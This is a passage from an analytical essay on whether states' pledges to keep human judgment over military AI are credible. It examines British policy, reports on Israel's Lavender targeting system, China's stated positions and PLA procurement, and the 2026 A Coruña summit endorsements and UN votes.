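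The Lords inquiry ended in December 2023 with the report *Proceed with Caution*. It urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and to give Parliament enough time and information to anticipate problems instead of reacting to them. In February 2024 the government declined to adopt a definition. The committee had existed only for this inquiry, so it could not press the point. Members of Parliament can still put written questions to ministers. In July 2026 one asked how effective the armed forces' adoption of AI and drones had been. The ministry's reply, published as UK Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026), listed billions of pounds of spending but gave no assessment of effectiveness.

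In May 2026 the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that some officials wanted human involvement to become optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that Britain needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required", because its adversaries would not care about having a human in the loop. He said his view was consistent with existing policy and some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

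Carns was probably right about the 2022 policy. It refers to weapons that select targets, so it never required humans to always choose them. The newspaper had described such a requirement, and Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) repeated the description.

By early December the government had not announced a change of policy. A few weeks after the article appeared, the UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) set aside £1.8 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, "deciders" and weapons so that forces can strike faster. The plan's chapters on targeting and AI do not remove people from the choice of targets, and the ministry promises new policies on the responsible use of AI. Luke Pollard, a defense minister, has told Parliament that people must be involved when the armed forces use weapons that detect, select and engage targets, according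 to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*.

The report of an imminent change is therefore unconfirmed, though there is real pressure for one. In February the government had also begun reviewing its regulation of uncrewed and autonomous systems. The phrase "context-appropriate" may allow it to loosen its practice without changing the text.

Britain also changed prime ministers over the summer, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer without a general election. The studies of alliances suggested that a new leader with the same supporters seldom abandons commitments, and Burnham has kept the policy while expanding the programs. He signed an agreement with Ukraine in August to train British military AI on its battlefield data, and announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy in September. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*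 (Cole and Wilkinson 2026) warns that Britain relies heavily on American technology, and calls for mandatory testing and more transparency. That reliance makes Britain's promise less credible to a rival. A targeting program built in the United States might largely determine how much a British officer sees before approving a strike, and Parliament cannot summon its makers from abroad.

### Israel: exposure without much punishment

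In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israel's military was using an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it had marked as many as 37,000 people and that officers knew it was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

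One officer spending 20 seconds on each target could approve 180 an hour. With a 10 percent error rate, about 18 of those people would not be militants.

The military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that a person approved the targets, so the dispute is about what officers did. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs that might settle the dispute. Abraham and Rachel Szor returned to the subject in the 2026 documentary *NAZA*, and Israel still denies the allegations, as Cole and Wilkinson note.

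Israel had given no rival a pledge about human judgment, so its use of Lavender did not break the kind of promise Beijing might worry about. But the claim that human approval of Lavender's targets became a formality is the best documented of its kind, and it became public only six months after the war began, while the secret programs in the earlier case histories took at least four years to come out. Lavender involved thousands of strikes and many officers, some of whom were troubled by what they had done.

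Israeli courts could have applied an existing rule to Lavender. In a 2006 ruling on the military's policy of killing suspected militants, the Supreme Court required well-founded information about a person's role before an attack and an independent investigation afterwards. A 20-second check would be hard to reconcile with that ruling, but no published judgment has tested Lavender against it. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, has not held a public inquiry into the system either. Members of its foreign affairs and defense committee may have asked about it in private, since the committee does much of its work behind closed doors.

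In September 2025 Microsoft, a foreign company, cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry, one of the clearer consequences of reporting on Israel's military technology. Journalists had reported that military intelligence was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Insiders could also see that leaking was risky. That November police arrested Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, the military's former chief lawyer, after she admitted approving the leak of a video that appeared to show soldiers abusing a detainee.

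In the worked example, a leader gained 10 by breaking her promise and lost 20 if exposed. If a country at war punishes her only a quarter as much, she loses 5, which is less than she gains, so she will break the promise even if she is certain to be caught. Israel's experience fits this case better than one in which secrecy protects the leader. Voters Myrick surveyed also cared more about whether an operation succeeded than whether the government had hidden it.

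### What China has promised

At the February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, the Chinese delegate Li Chijiang called on all countries to ensure that "relevant weapon systems always remain under human control". He added that China would stay out of any AI arms race and be open about its policy, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China also endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in the Lima statement.

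"Always remain under human control" sounds stricter than anything in Directive 3000.09, but its strictness depends largely on which weapons count as "relevant". In 2018 China told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that the weapons at issue had five basic characteristics, including that nobody could stop them once they had started and that they could learn on their own beyond human expectations. A drone that chose its own victims but could be switched off would not meet that description. China could therefore support a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons and still build most of the weapons that worry its rivals. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, calls China's position "strategically ambiguous". Britain's older definition gave it similar freedom.

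China has not published an equivalent of the American directive, so foreign analysts cannot compare one edition with the next. It has no opposition party that might release government records after an election, and a reporter who described a classified unit's habits would probably go to prison. Outsiders have to rely on spies, defectors and the documents a large bureaucracy produces. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied thousands of purchase requests the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had issued since 2022. Hiebert reports that they found the PLA was developing prototypes that could pilot uncrewed combat vehicles and "identify and strike targets on land, at sea, and in space".

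Purchase requests show what a military wants, but not what it has put into service or how closely a crew supervises it. They are still better evidence than speeches because the officials who write them need suppliers to understand them.

### Whether the Party's grip keeps humans in charge

Some analysts think the Communist Party has its own reasons to keep China's promise, so outsiders need not take it on trust. The PLA serves the Party, not the state, and Mao Zedong's rule that the Party commands the gun still governs it. Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, and has the final say on all major military questions. A leader who has spent years bringing the generals under his control would be reluctant to let a machine start a battle he had not ordered. He might also fear that whoever controlled the software could turn it against him. If this is right,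 a rival could rely on China to keep humans in control without inspecting its command posts.

But the wish for control can also encourage the use of AI. More than half of the PLA's top officers have lost their posts since Xi began a crackdown on corruption in 2022, and the Georgetown researchers suggest that the PLA is buying AI partly to offset the leadership's growing distrust of its commanders. Software does not have a commander's motives for corruption or disloyalty. The PLA has also complained for about a decade that many of its commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make decisions under pressure, so a program that offers them a plan would be attractive.

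The Party-control argument supports China's nuclear promise fairly well, but it barely supports the promise about other weapons. Xi has strong reason to keep for himself the decision to start a war or launch a nuclear missile, because a machine that made that decision would be replacing him. He has much less reason to protect a captain's power to choose which truck to hit, and he may trust the machine more than the captain.

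The purchase requests fit this pattern because they include systems for finding and striking targets. Some of the PLA's writing fits it too. In 2025 a commentary in its newspaper, PLA Daily, argued that AI should not replace commanders and recommended that people plan while machines carry out the plan. That would keep the commander in charge but still let a weapon pick its targets.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the American military, which no party controls, also reserves nuclear launch for the president and automates many lower decisions. It would be better evidence if new targeting systems required approval from a political commissar, one of the Party officers who share authority with PLA commanders, or sent a record of each strike to the Party's own organization. Either requirement would clearly show that the Party's wish for control was shaping how the PLA uses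 AI. Foreign analysts could look for such requirements in training manuals and purchase requests.

Even the nuclear promise made in Lima doesn't cover the sensors and software that would warn Xi of an attack. The Pentagon has said in its yearly reports on China's military that the PLA is moving toward launching its missiles on warning, before the first warhead lands. Xi would then have only minutes to decide, and would depend on those systems.

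### How Beijing reads American promises

Theories of democratic credibility depend on a rival noticing Congress, the courts and the press and finding them reassuring. Chinese officials and commentators seldom describe these institutions as reassuring in public.

After the A Coruña summit, Jin Liang argued in Beijing Daily, a newspaper run by the city's Party committee, that the United States had not signed the declaration because it wants to keep its technological lead, avoid transparency and preserve "strategic ambiguity" about autonomous weapons while presenting itself as a responsible user of AI. In Geopolitechs' account of the article, Jin treats the United States as one actor with one strategy and leaves Congress, judges and reporters out of his explanation. This is a single article for a Chinese audience, and the PLA's analysts may be more discerning in private.

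In the dispute over Taiwan, Chinese officials see Congress as a cause of broken promises. The United States recognized the government in Beijing in January 1979, and that April the Taiwan Relations Act, which provides for arms sales to the island, became law. In a 1993 white paper, the Chinese government complained that Congress had passed the act scarcely three months after the two countries' joint communiqué and that many of its clauses contravened that agreement. When Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, American officials said that Congress made its own decisions. China's foreign ministry rejected this, arguing that Congress is part of the US government and has to follow its policy.

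The ministry may not have believed its own argument. In 2021 the Chinese embassy urged American companies to lobby against bills in Congress, which would have been pointless if Congress simply followed the president. Beijing seems to understand that Congress is independent and to expect that independence to work against China.

Yet the same history supports the case for a statute. In August 1982, President Ronald Reagan's administration told Beijing in another communiqué that it intended to reduce arms sales to Taiwan gradually. Reagan then signed a secret memo, declassified only in 2019, that made any reduction depend on China's peaceful conduct. The sales never ended. Reagan could secretly attach a condition to an executive promise, while the Taiwan Relations Act has bound every president since Jimmy Carter. A Chinese analyst who drew this lesson would give little weight to a Pentagon directive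 on human judgment and more to the clauses now before Congress.

Chinese officials trust the American press when it exposes wrongdoing. The government's yearly reports on human rights in the United States quote American newspapers at length. After Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance programs in 2013, the state news agency Xinhua called the United States the "biggest villain in our age" in cyberspace. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records two years later, but China's official commentary has covered the spying far more than the correction. Officials who read the press this way would treat each exposed breach of a human-judgment pledge as proof of American bad faith, and the absence of exposures as proof of secrecy. The free press could then reduce Beijing's trust even if it reduced the number of breaches.

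In this reading, elections do not make promises more credible either. *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, a 2023 paper by China's foreign ministry, listed agreements and organizations that the United States had left, including the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the Paris climate agreement. Most of the departures came under President Trump, but the ministry presented them as a national habit. Beijing already argues, as Patell and Guest worry, that a promise may not survive a change of government.

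### The summit that both powers refused to endorse

The A Coruña meeting was the third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. Delegates considered a non-binding, 20-point declaration that included human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). Endorsing it would have committed a government to very little. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) gives the American and Chinese positions at all three meetings.

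| Summit | United States | China | States endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | More than 50 |
| Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Declined | More than 60 |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Declined | Declined | 45 |

The 2026 figure comes from the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), which lists the states that endorsed it later as well as the about 35 that signed at the summit. The summit had 85 participating countries.

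The United States stopped endorsing the texts after an election, and China had already stopped without any change of leader. The democracy's position was therefore about as unstable as the autocracy's, and a 2023 prediction that the democracy would stay and the autocracy would leave would have been wrong by 2026. The American refusal came after the fall in the country's democracy score, so weaker institutions could explain it, but so could the new administration's dislike of many international agreements. A single change of position is not enough to separate these causes.

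Most of the 45 endorsers are democracies, but this is weaker evidence in democracies' favor than it looks. Twenty-four endorsers belong to NATO, and Morocco, Pakistan, Singapore and Turkey signed although V-Dem classes none of them as a democracy. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all have elected governments and border Russia or its ally Belarus, did not sign. Fear of Russia might explain their absence, but Finland, Norway and Ukraine also border Russia, and they signed. Some governments hesitated for a reason unrelated to AI. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that several delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies had made them reluctant to sign joint agreements.

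The nine nuclear-armed states are a harder test than the full list because they have more to lose by accepting limits. Britain, France and Pakistan signed, while the United States, Israel, India, China, Russia and North Korea did not. If India counts as a democracy, which V-Dem disputes, two of the five democracies endorsed the text, compared with one of the four other states. A different decision by one country could erase that difference.

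The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) reports that Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defense minister, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", because each fears limiting its own forces while a less scrupulous enemy does not. Jin used the same term in Beijing Daily and added that rules on military AI are hard to verify or enforce. The Netherlands signed and China did not, so this shared view does not explain their different decisions. But it suggests that officials in both kinds of state worry more about what the other side can hide than about how it chooses its leaders.

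Votes at the United Nations also don't divide neatly by regime. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted for it, India and Russia voted against it, and China and Israel abstained. In the 2023 talks, a Russian diplomat said that while many delegations gave priority to human control, Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". At the 2025 assembly the United States joined Russia in opposing two resolutions on the risks of military AI.

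The assembly also passed a resolution in 2025 on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. All the nuclear-armed states voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS. Four of them had already promised human control over nuclear use. China and the United States did so in Lima, and in 2022 Britain, France and the United States jointly promised to keep people involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision. The three democracies' promise was much broader than the Lima sentence, but like China, they did not vote for other countries' resolution, which might have held them to something similar.

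Britain had long considered existing law on autonomous weapons sufficient, but it has now joined a consensus to prepare a new instrument, UA.News reports. The talks continue under the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. Negotiators are to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The convention's members decide by consensus, so the United States and China must both have let the plan proceed, and either could still block the result.
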